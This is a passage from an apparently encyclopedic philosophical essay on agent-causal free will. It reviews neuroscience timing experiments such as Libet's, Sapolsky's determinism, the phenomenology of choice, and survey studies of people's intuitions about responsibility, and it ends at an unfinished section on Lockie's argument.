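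This is close to Buchak's answer to the rollback argument, but here it conflicts more directly with physics. Standard quantum mechanics assigns a probability to every possible result of a measurement, including in brains, so Steward has to deny that it covers everything a brain does.

Steward discusses Nancy Cartwright, who argues that even the laws of physics hold only when other things are equal. Cartwright points out that no physicist can predict where a banknote will land when the wind carries it across a square. Most physicists would blame this on their ignorance of the wind, and Steward doubts that Cartwright's claim is true of laws like Newton's. Still, an agent-causalist who questions how far the laws of physics extend avoids Pereboom's two options.

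### What would count as evidence

The replies differ over what we should expect to see if someone could carry out the test.

| View | Evidence for agent causes | Evidence against agent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents override the laws (Nayakar and Srikanth) | Brain events depart from the physical chances during choices but not at other times | Brain events during choices match the physical chances |
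| No law fixes the chances of choices (Steward) | Frequencies don't settle under matching conditions | Frequencies settle on the physical value |
| Chances move with what agents do (Runyan) | None from the frequencies | The brain is deterministic |
| Agents are part of the laws (Baker) | None from the frequencies, if the usual chances hold | The brain is deterministic |
| A match is not improbable (Taggart) | A departure, since agents are able to depart | None from a match alone |
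| Statistical laws create no coincidence (Müller) | None from a match | The brain is deterministic |

Even a departure from the statistical laws would not prove that agents caused it, because physicists might have missed some ordinary physical influence. The departure would be better evidence for agent causes if it appeared when people made choices for reasons and disappeared when similar brain events happened without a choice.

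Runyan also suggests that an agent's influence might be a variable missing from the best statistical model of an indeterministic brain. The model would contain an error term for the behaviour that the neural variables can't predict, and the agent might account for some of it. But if choices always fit the chances, as he thinks, the errors will look like pure noise, just as they should if there are no agent causes.

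Agent-causal views that predict no difference from ordinary physics are safe from empirical refutation, but they are also harder to support. Baker says that empirical considerations alone couldn't provide evidence against an integrated agent. If so, they couldn't provide evidence for one either, and an agent-causalist would need some other reason to believe that such agents exist. The theory is also more complicated than one without such agents and predicts nothing more.

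This does not make it false or meaningless. Physicists still argue over whether Bohm's theory or the many-worlds interpretation is right, although no experiment has distinguished between them. An agent-causalist can similarly claim that citing Alice as the cause explains why she lied on this occasion, which the chances leave open.

A more serious and familiar problem is that she has no influence, at the moment of choice, on how likely she is to lie. Runyan's evidence makes this problem less severe. If one undetermined choice changes the chances of the next, Ellie's first few decisions may help make her a talkative student or a silent one without violating the laws. Her later habits would then be partly her own doing, although the chance that she would form them existed before her first decision.

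## What brain experiments show about choice

Neuroscientists can record what the brain does shortly before a choice, though they can't calculate the physical chance of that choice. Several have found signals that appear before people are aware of deciding, and some writers have concluded from this that free will is an illusion.

### Libet's clock

The best-known experiment is reported in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983). The physiologist Benjamin Libet and his team asked six students to flick their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. Each student watched a spot of light circling a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first wanted to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that builds up before voluntary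 movements. Because it is hard to see in a single trial, the team averaged 40 trials at a time. The main results come from five of the six students.

The students reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. When all the movements in a series had felt spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported time on average, and always at least about 150 milliseconds before it. When the students had planned some of the movements, it began about 800 milliseconds before the reported time. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. Libet thought there was still time to veto the movement, so he did not conclude that free will is an illusion.

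A 2023 review by Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, found that later studies have generally confirmed this order of events, but the reviewers don't trust the reported times. A full replication in 2018 put the urge to move 105 milliseconds later than Libet had. Pockett (2013), in *If Free Will Did Not Exist, It Would Be Necessary to Invent It*, describes experiments in which researchers misled people into thinking they had moved later than they had. These people also reported deciding later, so they seem to have inferred the time of their decision partly after the fact.

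It is also unclear how much the students were deciding at that moment. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 article, points out that they had already consciously decided to move a finger when they agreed to do the task, leaving only the exact timing open. Alice, by contrast, has a minute to weigh her reasons for lying and for telling the truth.

### Seconds ahead

A readiness potential before a wrist movement might indicate only that some movement is coming. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, therefore gave people a choice between two buttons, one for each hand. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched a letter that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they chose a button, pressed it at once, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The researchers tested 36 people beforehand,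 scanned 14 who pressed both buttons about equally often, and analysed the data from 12.

The researchers trained a computer program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses, then tested it on trials not used in training. Patterns in two regions, one at the front of the brain and one further back, predicted the choice 7 seconds before the participant was aware of making it. The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the activity of neurons, so the real lead may have been up to 10 seconds. Participants' errors in reporting when they became aware of their choice are far too small to explain this lead.

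The accuracy was much less impressive, at 50 to 60 per cent for these early regions, when guessing would give 50. A program that is right 60 per cent of the time removes about 0.03 of the one bit of uncertainty in an even choice. In a press release carried by the German science news service idw, the researchers said that the study didn't conclusively rule out free will, because they didn't know whether a person could still reverse a decision that these regions had prepared.

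### Single neurons

*Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) reports an experiment on 12 people with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began. The patients did a version of Libet's task, pressing a key when they felt the urge, while the electrodes recorded 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a few neighbouring ones.

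Of the 760 units in the medial frontal lobe, 128 changed their firing rate in the last 400 milliseconds before the reported decision, some speeding up and others slowing down. A program using the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, could detect the coming decision with over 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patient reported it.

This result is much stronger than the scanner's, but the task was easier. The program had to distinguish activity shortly before a decision from activity a second or two earlier, in trials that all ended with a key press. It did not have to predict whether a press would follow, and similar activity might also occur when people don't go on to move. The researchers also pooled neurons from different patients to reach that accuracy. In a small extra test, three patients could choose which hand to use,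 and the activity of their neurons predicted the hand well above chance. Fried and colleagues leave open whether the changes in firing cause the decision.

### Random drift towards a threshold

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the readiness potential is largely a product of averaging. In their model, the brain's activity wanders at random, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. The level of activity, u, changes like this:

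du = (I − ku)dt + cξ√dt

Here I is a weak, steady push from having agreed to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is random noise, and c sets the size of the noise. The activity rises towards I/k and then fluctuates around it until a run of upward fluctuations carries it over the threshold.

If we repeatedly film a boat drifting at random in a harbour and keep only the last minute before it touches the wall, then on average it will appear to approach the wall steadily. The readiness potential could arise in the same way, because researchers line up their recordings by the moment of movement and then average them. The decision would then come when the activity crosses the threshold, rather than unconsciously at the start of the slope, and most of the gap that Libet found between the brain's decision and the person's awareness would disappear.

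The model accounts for how long people wait before moving and for the shape of the readiness potential until about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, later made the model's noise more realistic by correlating it from one moment to the next, as in real neurons. Triggiani and colleagues report that Schurger also predicted that people who wait longer before moving will report an earlier urge, relative to the movement, and that the data strongly supported this.

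Other models fit much of the same evidence. In one, activity rises in a straight line whose steepness varies at random from trial to trial, so the steepness on a given trial already fixes when the person will move. We therefore can't determine from the waiting times and the average shape of the potential whether the outcome stays open until the end.

### Choices that matter

In Schurger's model, random fluctuations determine when someone moves because she has no reason to prefer one moment to another. If she has reasons, they should largely determine her decision, and the readiness potential should shrink or vanish. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this on 18 people choosing between pairs of charities. In some rounds, the participant's choice determined which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity would receive $500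 whatever the participant chose.

People took about 2.3 seconds to make the choices that counted and 1 second to make the arbitrary ones. Their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time when the choice counted and 52 per cent when it didn't. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices, but it was not significantly different from zero before the choices that counted.

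The second finding is less secure than the first. A statistical test for the absence of the potential was inconclusive until the team measured the potential against a baseline closer to the movement. Also, 5 of the 18 people had a significant slope before important choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. The study doesn't show that important choices begin consciously, since some other unconscious process might come first. But it gives a good reason not to draw conclusions about Alice from experiments in which people flick their wrists.

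### The newest timing studies

Researchers have begun to interrupt people before they act instead of asking them to remember when they decided. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On about half the trials, a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to hold back and say whether they had already been preparing to move. In the 20 students with a visible readiness potential, the early part of the potential was no stronger when they said yes than when they said no.

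Earlier studies of this kind had found a link. Gavenas and colleagues reproduced it by including trials in which the tone came so late that the student pressed the key anyway. The link may therefore reflect movements that people could no longer stop.

Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, again found a link between brain activity and conscious intention, this time with a more natural task. Their 51 participants typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals, and when a tone occasionally interrupted them, they reported whether they were about to type a word. People became aware of an intention more than a second before they would have begun typing, and activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger when they reported one. The results may differ from Gavenas's because someone who has just remembered the word "otter" has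 a specific word to type, whereas Gavenas's students chose only when to act.

A conscious intention a second before the action leaves much more time for consciousness to affect it than Libet's fifth of a second. But unconscious preparation may still come first. Triggiani and colleagues describe an experiment in which a computer predicted from live scalp recordings when people were about to move, and the people then reported what they were thinking. In about 30 per cent of cases they were not thinking of moving. The computer's false alarm rate was 15 per cent, so false alarms could explain only about half of these cases. In the other half, the brain may have been preparing a movement that the person didn't yet know about.

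Pockett thinks there is already enough evidence to reject any kind of free will that requires people to start their actions consciously. She adds that free will need not require this, since a person includes her unconscious brain processes and usually makes her longer-term decisions consciously. Chisholm could give a similar answer, because he thought that an agent can cause an event in her brain without knowing it. He could say that Libet's students caused whatever began the movement, before they noticed any urge. This answer fits the data but gives up part of the view's appeal, since agent causation is supposed to be what we are aware of when we decide.

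### What a prediction would have to show

Libet's results don't show that an action was inevitable before the person willed it, though *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, a paper from May 2026, still presents them that way. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, we can predict its tosses with 60 per cent accuracy by always guessing heads, even if nothing determines how any of them land. Predictability at this level also fits O'Connor's view that reasons affect how likely a free choice is.

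The evidence for determinism would be stronger if predictions of choices like Alice's, in which there are good reasons on both sides, kept getting closer to 100 per cent accuracy as instruments improved. Three hundred correct predictions in a row would make an error rate above 1 per cent unlikely, because a predictor with a 1 per cent error rate would get that many right in a row only about once in 20 attempts. However long the run, some smaller error rate would still be possible.

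The timing of the prediction also matters. If a scientist could predict Alice's answer perfectly half a second before she was aware of choosing it, a libertarian could say that Alice had made an undetermined choice just before the prediction. That reply would not work if the prediction came from a scan taken before her friend asked his question. A libertarian might still say, as Kane does, that Alice's earlier free choices had formed the character that settled her answer, but could not say this about every choice if the predictions always worked.

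Perfect predictions of people's choices would refute the more common view that agent causes leave two options open, but not Markosian's view that an agent can cause what earlier events made inevitable. Predictions that stopped improving at 80 per cent accuracy would not establish agent causes, since the remaining errors might come from chance or something nobody had measured.

### Is there chance in the brain?

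Libertarian accounts of free will require undetermined events in the brain to affect choices, and neurons seem to fire irregularly. Fried and colleagues found that the intervals between a neuron's signals varied about as much as they would if the signals came at random.

Neurons in a living brain fire irregularly, but much of this irregularity may come from the varying input that each neuron receives. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into neurons in slices of rat brain, and the neurons fired at nearly the same moments each time, to within about a millisecond. The connections between neurons are less reliable, and a signal often reaches one without releasing the chemical that would pass it on. Biologists describe this release with probabilities, but the jostling of molecules could produce this variation even if determinism is true.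 Whether any of the chance is fundamental depends partly on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

There is fairly good evidence that fluctuations, whatever their origin, influence trivial choices, such as when to move a finger. Maoz and colleagues think that they do not drive important ones. This would be a problem for libertarians, who most need choices to be open when something is at stake. But their results don't entirely rule out a role for fluctuations in important choices. Participants chose between two charities, and when they had rated the two similarly, they went against their ratings 17 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when the ratings were far apart. Chance might tip such close decisions, which resemble Balaguer's torn decisions, but participants might equally have changed their minds for reasons the ratings didn't capture.

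### Sapolsky's case from biology

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, argues for hard determinism in *Determined* (2023) without relying on Libet. He thinks the last half-second before an action matters less than where the intention came from. To explain why a man pulled a trigger, Sapolsky starts with the neurons that moved the man's finger and asks what made them fire. What the man had just seen and heard played a part, as did his hormones that morning. Stress over the previous months had altered his brain, which adolescence, childhood and conditions in the womb had already shaped. His genes and the culture his ancestors created had influenced him even earlier. Sapolsky argues that each stage results from earlier ones, and that the man controlled none of the first ones.

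Sapolsky says he would believe in free will if someone showed him a neuron, or a brain, that produced behaviour independently of this whole history. He rejects the usual counterarguments. Chaotic systems are unpredictable but still deterministic. Complex wholes have properties that their parts lack, but the parts go on working as before. Quantum events are too small to affect behaviour, and if they did, they would make it random, not free. He concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise, and that we should restrain dangerous people without hating them, as we keep a car with failed brakes off the road.

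One criticism is that the evidence shows influence, not determination. Childhood abuse makes violence more likely, but many abused children never become violent. Sapolsky can reply that each new discovery explains more of what people do, and the trend points towards a complete explanation. That is reasonable, but the same discoveries would also fit a world in which biology determines only how likely each action is. Some of his examples are also disputed. He cites a study of Israeli judges who granted parole much less often just before a meal break, but other researchers replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to have their hearings at the end of a session.

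Critics also object to his test for free will. A neuron that fired independently of its whole history would be out of control, and no libertarian thinks freedom means having such a neuron. Compatibilists think biologists who explain how brains respond to reasons are explaining free will, not refuting it.

Sapolsky's answer to compatibilists is that nobody chose the brain that makes her good or bad at responding to reasons. This is close to Galen Strawson's regress argument, and it too doesn't depend on determinism. So Sapolsky's argument against responsibility depends less on biology than it appears to, and it gives no new reason to doubt that Alice can be to blame without having made her own character. His biological evidence is a bigger problem for the agent-causalist, who has to say that something remains for Alice to settle once her genes, upbringing, hormones and reasons have all had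 their effect. No experiment has yet shown that nothing remains, but the more of people's choices these factors explain, the less there is for her to settle.

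## How choice feels, and what surveys of ordinary judgement show

While her friend waits, it seems to Alice that she could lie or tell the truth, and that she herself will bring about whichever she does. Her decision doesn't feel like the result of Sapolsky's chain of hormones, upbringing and genes. Libertarians have long treated this experience as evidence that people are free. Many also say that ordinary people share their view of what freedom requires. Researchers have begun to test both claims.

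### The argument from experience

Reid held that we all have a natural conviction that we act freely, and that we have as much reason to trust it as to trust our senses. In 1951 the Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell asked his readers to observe themselves choosing. He reported that when he did so, he could not doubt that the choice between two open possibilities was his to make, "here and now, quite absolutely".

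O'Connor gives a fuller description, quoted at length in Honma and Inarimori's *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (2025). He imagines deciding whether to go for a walk on a cool autumn evening. He is aware of motives for going and for staying in, and his mood rules out some things he could conceivably do. Among the remaining options, what he does seems to be up to him, and his decision is "no mere vector sum of internal and external forces". It seems to him both that he could do otherwise and that he is the source of what he does.

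Deery and Nahmias (2023), in *The Experience of Free Agency*, describe a long tradition, from Reid to O'Connor, of treating such experiences as evidence for libertarian free will. Applied to Alice, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. When Alice decides, it seems to her that either answer is open and that she herself, rather than her reasons, produces the decision.
2. It is reasonable to believe that things are as they seem unless there are strong reasons for doubt.
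3. There are no strong reasons to doubt this appearance.
4. So it is reasonable for Alice to believe that either answer is open and that she produces the decision.

*Phenomenal Abilities* (Deery, Bedke and Nichols 2013) quotes O'Connor's defence of the second premise. He admits that the experience could be an illusion, but thinks that if we doubted it without strong reasons, we would also have to doubt much of what we think we know about the world.

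A critic can accept this and reject the third premise. Pereboom, for example, thinks free choices could match the statistical laws only by an incredible coincidence, which would be a strong reason for doubt. So the argument from experience can't replace a reply to the objections from physics and luck.

### A strong version and a weak one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of the argument from experience. On the strong version, we experience our actions as coming about in just the way that some libertarian theory requires. For an agent-causalist, Alice experiences her decision as undetermined and as caused by her. On the weak version, she experiences it only as free, and a separate philosophical argument is used to show that nothing is free unless it is undetermined.

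The weak version is easier to believe because it says less about what Alice feels. But it gives a compatibilist no reason to change his mind, since he agrees that she feels free and rejects the argument that adds indeterminism. It is more useful against hard determinists. Someone who already accepts the Consequence Argument could use the weak version to conclude that people are free and that determinism is therefore false.

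The strong version would give incompatibilists independent support, but philosophers disagree about whether it describes the experience of choice correctly. John Stuart Mill asked in what sense he was conscious that he could have chosen to commit murder. He answered that whenever we imagine having acted differently, we imagine that we knew or wanted something different beforehand. If Mill is right, the feeling is compatible with determinism.

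Terry Horgan argues that people who disagree with Mill confuse two claims. Alice can tell by introspection that she doesn't experience her decision as determined by her earlier states, but it doesn't follow that she experiences it as *not* determined by them. Similarly, a passenger on a smooth flight doesn't feel the plane moving at 900 kilometres an hour, but she doesn't feel it standing still either. Richard Holton adds that even if Alice does feel that her beliefs and desires don't determine her choice, something she isn't aware of, such as the state of her neurons, might still determine it.

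The second part of the experience, being the source of an action, is just as disputed. Horgan accepts that when you move your arm, you experience it as moved by you and not by your own mental states. Tim Bayne thinks the self in this experience may be only the location of the mental events that cause the action. Libertarians disagree among themselves too. O'Connor thinks agent causation captures the experience, while Searle thinks the event-causal view does. Ginet says it only seems *as if* we directly make our actions happen, and he denies that we are agent causes. If libertarians can't agree on whether the experience represents agent causation, the experience is weak evidence for agent causation in particular.

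### Can a feeling reveal the laws of nature?

Both versions face another objection. Alice's choice can be undetermined in the required way only if the laws of physics, chemistry and biology leave open how her lips will move. Many philosophers find it incredible that she could learn this about the laws from how deciding feels. The weak version reaches the same conclusion about the laws with an extra step.

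The Stanford entry replies that we can sometimes infer facts about the laws of nature from our own experience. If you accurately experience yourself falling, for example, the laws do not rule out falling, and perhaps there must be something like a law of gravity. The objector therefore has to explain what is special about the experience of choosing.

We have organs that respond to falling, such as the balance organs in the inner ear, so people who aren't falling don't usually feel as if they are. But nobody has found an organ or a brain process that responds to whether earlier events determine a decision, and there is no obvious reason why choosing would feel different in a deterministic world.

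A libertarian can answer that we trust our eyes even though a perfect hallucination of a ladder would look just like a real one. But we have no reason to suspect that we are hallucinating ladders, whereas some physicists accept deterministic theories such as Bohm's. The example of falling refutes the general claim that we can't learn about the laws of nature from experience, but it doesn't show that we can learn about them from the experience of choosing.

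The sense of being the source can also be mistaken. In experiments by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, someone else moved participants' hands to point at an icon, and the participants felt more strongly that they had made the movement themselves if they had just heard the icon's name. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that their ratings never passed the halfway point of the scale when someone else made the movement, so the trick made them less sure without fooling them completely.

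Deery thinks compatibilists could accept even the strong version's description of the experience. He borrows an idea from David Chalmers about colour. A red apple looks as if a simple, uniform redness covers its surface, and there is good reason to think nothing physical has that property. We still say that people see the apple's colour correctly, because the apple has whatever property normally causes such experiences. Likewise, Alice's experience of open options might be accurate by ordinary standards, even in a deterministic world, if she has whatever abilities normally cause it.

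The comparison with colour is less reassuring for blame. It doesn't matter much if apples lack the simple redness they seem to have, but if we punish people because they deserve it, it may matter a great deal whether they have the power they seem to have or only the nearest thing to it.

### Asking people what choosing is like

Philosophers' reports of how choice feels conflict, and their theories may influence what they notice. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, therefore surveyed 96 undergraduates who had not yet studied the subject. They asked the students to imagine having made a tough decision and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", and then asked what they would mean by this. Sixty-two per cent said they could have chosen otherwise only if something, such as their desires, had been different. Thirty-five per cent said they could have done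 so even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3 per cent chose neither description.

Nahmias and colleagues also describe a forgotten experiment from 1927. The psychologist Honoria Wells and five other trained observers learned the tastes of eight liquids, then chose between two at a time over hundreds of trials. They mostly described thoughts and desires coming to mind and a choice following. When two drinks were about equally attractive or unpleasant, they felt less in control, and one said they "accepted rather than chose" a drink. This is awkward for libertarians like Kane and Balaguer, who look for freedom in close decisions like these. The observers did later report an activity of the self, but only after Wells told them to attend closely to something they felt was missing from their descriptions, so we can't tell whether they had learned to notice an experience they were already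 having or had begun to have a new one.

Deery and colleagues thought the 2004 survey was flawed because it asked about decisions that were both past and difficult. People who say after a difficult decision that they could not have done otherwise may be expressing commitment, as Martin Luther supposedly was when he refused to renounce his writings. The students may also not have understood the two descriptions.

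In their own studies, Deery and colleagues first presented people with a simple choice. Those who agreed that it felt as if they could go either way then learned about "causal completeness", the idea that earlier events fully cause everything that happens, including decisions. The researchers tested their understanding, corrected mistakes, and excluded the roughly 6 per cent who still got the answers wrong. The rest rated how much they agreed that the experience conflicts with causal completeness, from 1 (disagree completely) to 7 (agree completely). An average above 4 means people tended to see a conflict.

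| What people considered | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering an imaginary sled left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| Having steered a sled many years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| An imaginary gift to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| A real gift to one of two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| A real gift to trees or to children with cancer | 40 | 5.85 |
| Choosing one of two buttons, one of which won five cents | 41 | 5.34 |
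| Not knowing which button won the money | 38 | 2.66 |

According to the last row, people recognised that determinism is compatible with not knowing something, so they were not just agreeing with whatever the researchers suggested.

The wording may still have influenced the other results. The researchers taught participants that, under causal completeness, Barack Obama's decision to pick Joe Biden as his running mate "had to happen". Except in the sled cases, they then asked whether, on the same assumption, participants "couldn't really have chosen differently". Participants who agreed may only have been repeating what they had been taught. Agreement was weakest in the sled cases, where the questions asked whether something was *mistaken* about the feeling or about the claim to have had a choice.

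Honma and Inarimori add that learning about determinism may change how people recall the experience. They also criticise the comparison with not knowing. Compatibilists who explain the sense of open options by ignorance mean that Alice doesn't yet know which answer she will *choose*, but participants in the study were asked about not knowing which button won the money. Neither this research nor the 2004 survey tested the second part of the experience, so we don't know how many people would recognise O'Connor's description of being the source.

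Deery has since suggested how the feeling might arise in a deterministic world. To plan, Alice has to imagine each answer and what would follow from it, so she treats her choice as if it could go either way and ignores whatever will cause it. If a researcher then asks her to think of the same choice as part of a deterministic world, she sees only one answer as possible. The two ways of thinking seem to conflict, but Deery argues that they are compatible, like views of one building from close up and from far away. If he is right, people would report a conflict with determinism whether or not their choices are determined, so their reports don't help us find out whether they are.

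### Blame in a determined world

Other studies examine what people think about someone else's freedom. Kane once wrote that ordinary people are natural incompatibilists until clever philosophers talk them out of it, a remark that Under the Name of Reason's *incompatibilism* (2008) quotes in a post by Eddy Nahmias. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues challenged this view in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006).

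In the researchers' best-known story, a supercomputer uses the laws of nature and the present state of the world to deduce that a man named Jeremy will rob a bank. The computer is always right, and Jeremy robs the bank. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Another paper on folk intuitions about free will* (2014), 76 per cent of students surveyed said that he did it of his own free will. Most people gave similar answers about someone who saves a child from a burning building and someone who goes jogging.

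Some of the students may have meant only that nobody threatened Jeremy, which is the everyday sense of "of his own free will". But most people also said that Jeremy was to blame, and this is harder to explain away.

Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got the opposite result in 2007. They described Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and Universe B, in which earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. When they asked whether people in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, 86 per cent of participants said no. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent of them said that Bill was fully responsible.

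Nichols and Knobe suggested that people's ordinary standards are incompatibilist and that strong emotion interferes when they judge Bill. They called this interference a "performance error". Kimbrough points out that the term is purely psychological, so it doesn't imply that people who blame Bill are wrong. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, differences in emotional arousal also don't seem to be the reason people tend to blame individuals in concrete stories more readily than they blame people in general.

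Nahmias prefers another explanation. He thinks that when people hear that earlier events completely cause a decision, they assume that the person's thoughts and desires make no difference to it. But even in a deterministic world, Alice lies partly *because* she wants to spare her friend. In some of his stories, earlier events cause people's thoughts and desires, which cause their decisions, and a strong majority of participants judged these people free and responsible. In other stories, neural events completely cause the decisions, and fewer than 20 per cent judged the people free or responsible.

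David Rose and Nichols replied in 2013 that people may first judge that nobody is free in a deterministic world and then mistakenly conclude that thoughts make no difference. In their analysis, this order fit the data better.

### How many people understand determinism?

Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, tested for three mistakes people make about determinism. The first is thinking that it means thoughts and desires have no effect. The second is fatalism, the idea that the same thing would happen whatever anyone did. The third is assuming that people could act differently even with the same past and laws of nature. The researchers call this "intrusion" because it brings indeterminism into a deterministic story.

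Participants read about either Universe A or the supercomputer, then responded to four statements designed to detect one of the mistakes. Of the 585 participants, 81 per cent agreed with at least one statement, and 70 per cent still failed when the researchers averaged each person's four answers. Each participant took only one of the three tests, so the share of people who make at least one of these mistakes could be higher.

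The original questions produced mixed results. In the supercomputer story, 76 per cent said that Jeremy acted of his own free will and 80 per cent that he was blameworthy, much as Nahmias had found. But only 30 per cent denied that people in Universe A could be blameworthy, whereas in 2007 86 per cent had denied that they could be fully responsible. The wording differed slightly, so this was not an exact repeat of the earlier study.

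Some of the statements don't clearly detect mistakes. One says that in Universe A it isn't up to John whether he eats French fries. Van Inwagen would agree, and he understands determinism very well. The researchers tried to word the statements about thoughts having no effect so that incompatibilists wouldn't agree with them, but they seem to have failed with this one. Another statement says that John could have decided not to have the fries even though his decision was completely caused, which is what Lewis thought. The figure of 81 per cent therefore probably overstates the misunderstanding. Still, nobody who understood the story should think that what people want has no effect on what they do, or that a decision in Universe A could have been different after exactly the same past.

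The same problem affects the study's most striking correlation. In Universe A, people who agreed with the "intrusion" statements were much more likely to say that people there could have free will (the correlation was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers take this as a sign that ordinary thinking about free will is partly incompatibilist. But a compatibilist who thought John was free would also agree with some of the statements, such as the one about the fries.

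Five studies in *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (2015) found that people distinguish determinism from fatalism, but a sizeable minority thought that people can be free and responsible even when their actions are fated. This minority's answers about deterministic worlds may therefore reflect a refusal to give up free will in any circumstances, rather than a considered view that it is compatible with determinism. In a comment on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Samuel Murray reports that people tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism. If so, they may have no settled view for a survey to find.

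### Other countries, and professional philosophers

Most of these participants were American. In 2010 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked students in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia the abstract question about the two universes. Most students in each place said that our own universe is like Universe B and that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible.

In 2019 Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues reported a much larger survey, of more than 5,000 people in 20 countries. Participants tended to hold particular wrongdoers responsible even if the wrongdoers could not have done otherwise or were not the ultimate source of their actions. Whether a wrongdoer was the source mattered more to Americans, Europeans and people in the Middle East than to people in Asia. Across cultures, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that determinism rules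 out free will. Together, the two surveys suggest that people outside America also respond to abstract questions and concrete stories differently.

Professional philosophers are less evenly divided. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey had 1,785 respondents, mostly from English-speaking countries. About 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will, while the rest gave other answers. The survey didn't ask libertarians whether they believe in agent causation, so 19 per cent is only an upper limit on the share who hold a libertarian version of that view.

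### What the surveys can settle

Surveys can't establish whether anyone has free will. Many educated people expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving, but physicists don't revise the laws of motion because of this. A majority view among philosophers is better evidence than one among students, because philosophers have studied the arguments. But philosophers disagree about those arguments, so deciding which side is right still requires examining them.

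Surveys can help show what people mean by "free will". If nearly everyone used the phrase for a power that requires indeterminism, a compatibilist who showed that we have some other kind of control would not have shown that we have what people call free will. The results so far don't show that nearly everyone uses the phrase in either an incompatibilist or a compatibilist sense. They make it risky for a philosopher to say that her view is simply common sense, and Nahmias thinks this is relevant to who carries the burden of proof.

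Surveys of ordinary judgement provide little evidence about agent causation. Someone who says that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will has not told us whether she thinks that Jeremy caused the robbery as a substance or that his greed caused it. A researcher could ask, but the answers might depend heavily on how she explained the difference. Philosophers understand the difference, but the theory they already hold may shape how they experience their choices. In that case, their experience gives the theory no independent support.

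## Arguments that reasoning and responsibility presuppose freedom

The feeling of choosing and surveys of ordinary judgement cannot settle whether anyone has free will, so some libertarians start from practices and beliefs they think nobody can seriously give up. One argument starts from our practice of reasoning and asking each other for good reasons. Another, which van Inwagen defends, starts from the belief that people are sometimes to blame for what they do.

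### Epicurus, Kant and Popper

If Sapolsky is right that hard determinism is true, then his genes, upbringing and hormones made him believe in it, and similar causes made his critics disagree. Around 300 BC, Epicurus wrote that someone who thinks everything happens by necessity can't criticise a person who denies it, since "he admits that this too happens of necessity". *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2019) discusses another passage, in which Epicurus complains that such a person still argues as if his opponent were responsible for talking nonsense.

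Epicurus didn't explain why a belief is any worse for arising by necessity. Kant suggested a reason in 1785. If I thought that something outside my reason was directing my judgement, I would have to attribute the judgement to impulse instead of reason, so a rational being has to regard itself as free. Something similar seems true of practical decisions. In *Deliberation and the Possibility of Skepticism*, Chevarie-Cossette describes deliberation as a problem for the sceptic, because someone can hardly weigh up lying against telling the truth while believing that only one of them is an option. A determinist can answer that she needs to believe only that she doesn't yet know which she will do and that it depends on her thinking. Both beliefs could be true in a deterministic world.

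Karl Popper argued instead that if determinism is true, purely physical conditions explain all our beliefs, so we deceive ourselves when we think the force of an argument persuaded us. Chevarie-Cossette agrees that nobody would believe anything rationally if natural events caused our beliefs *instead of* reasons, but a determinist need not say this. If Sapolsky's reading of the evidence about hormones is one of the physical events that led to his belief, the evidence did help to persuade him. Whether a physicalist can say so depends on whether Kim's exclusion problem can be solved, and that problem would remain if determinism were false.

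A commenter on a blog post by the philosopher Robert Lockie argued that being determined doesn't make an answer unreliable. A calculator's circuits determine that it will show 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, and the answer is right because the designers made the circuits match arithmetic. A libertarian can reply that a calculator doesn't believe anything, and that a justified belief has to be more than reliable. Lockie tries to explain what else justification requires.

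### Lockie's version

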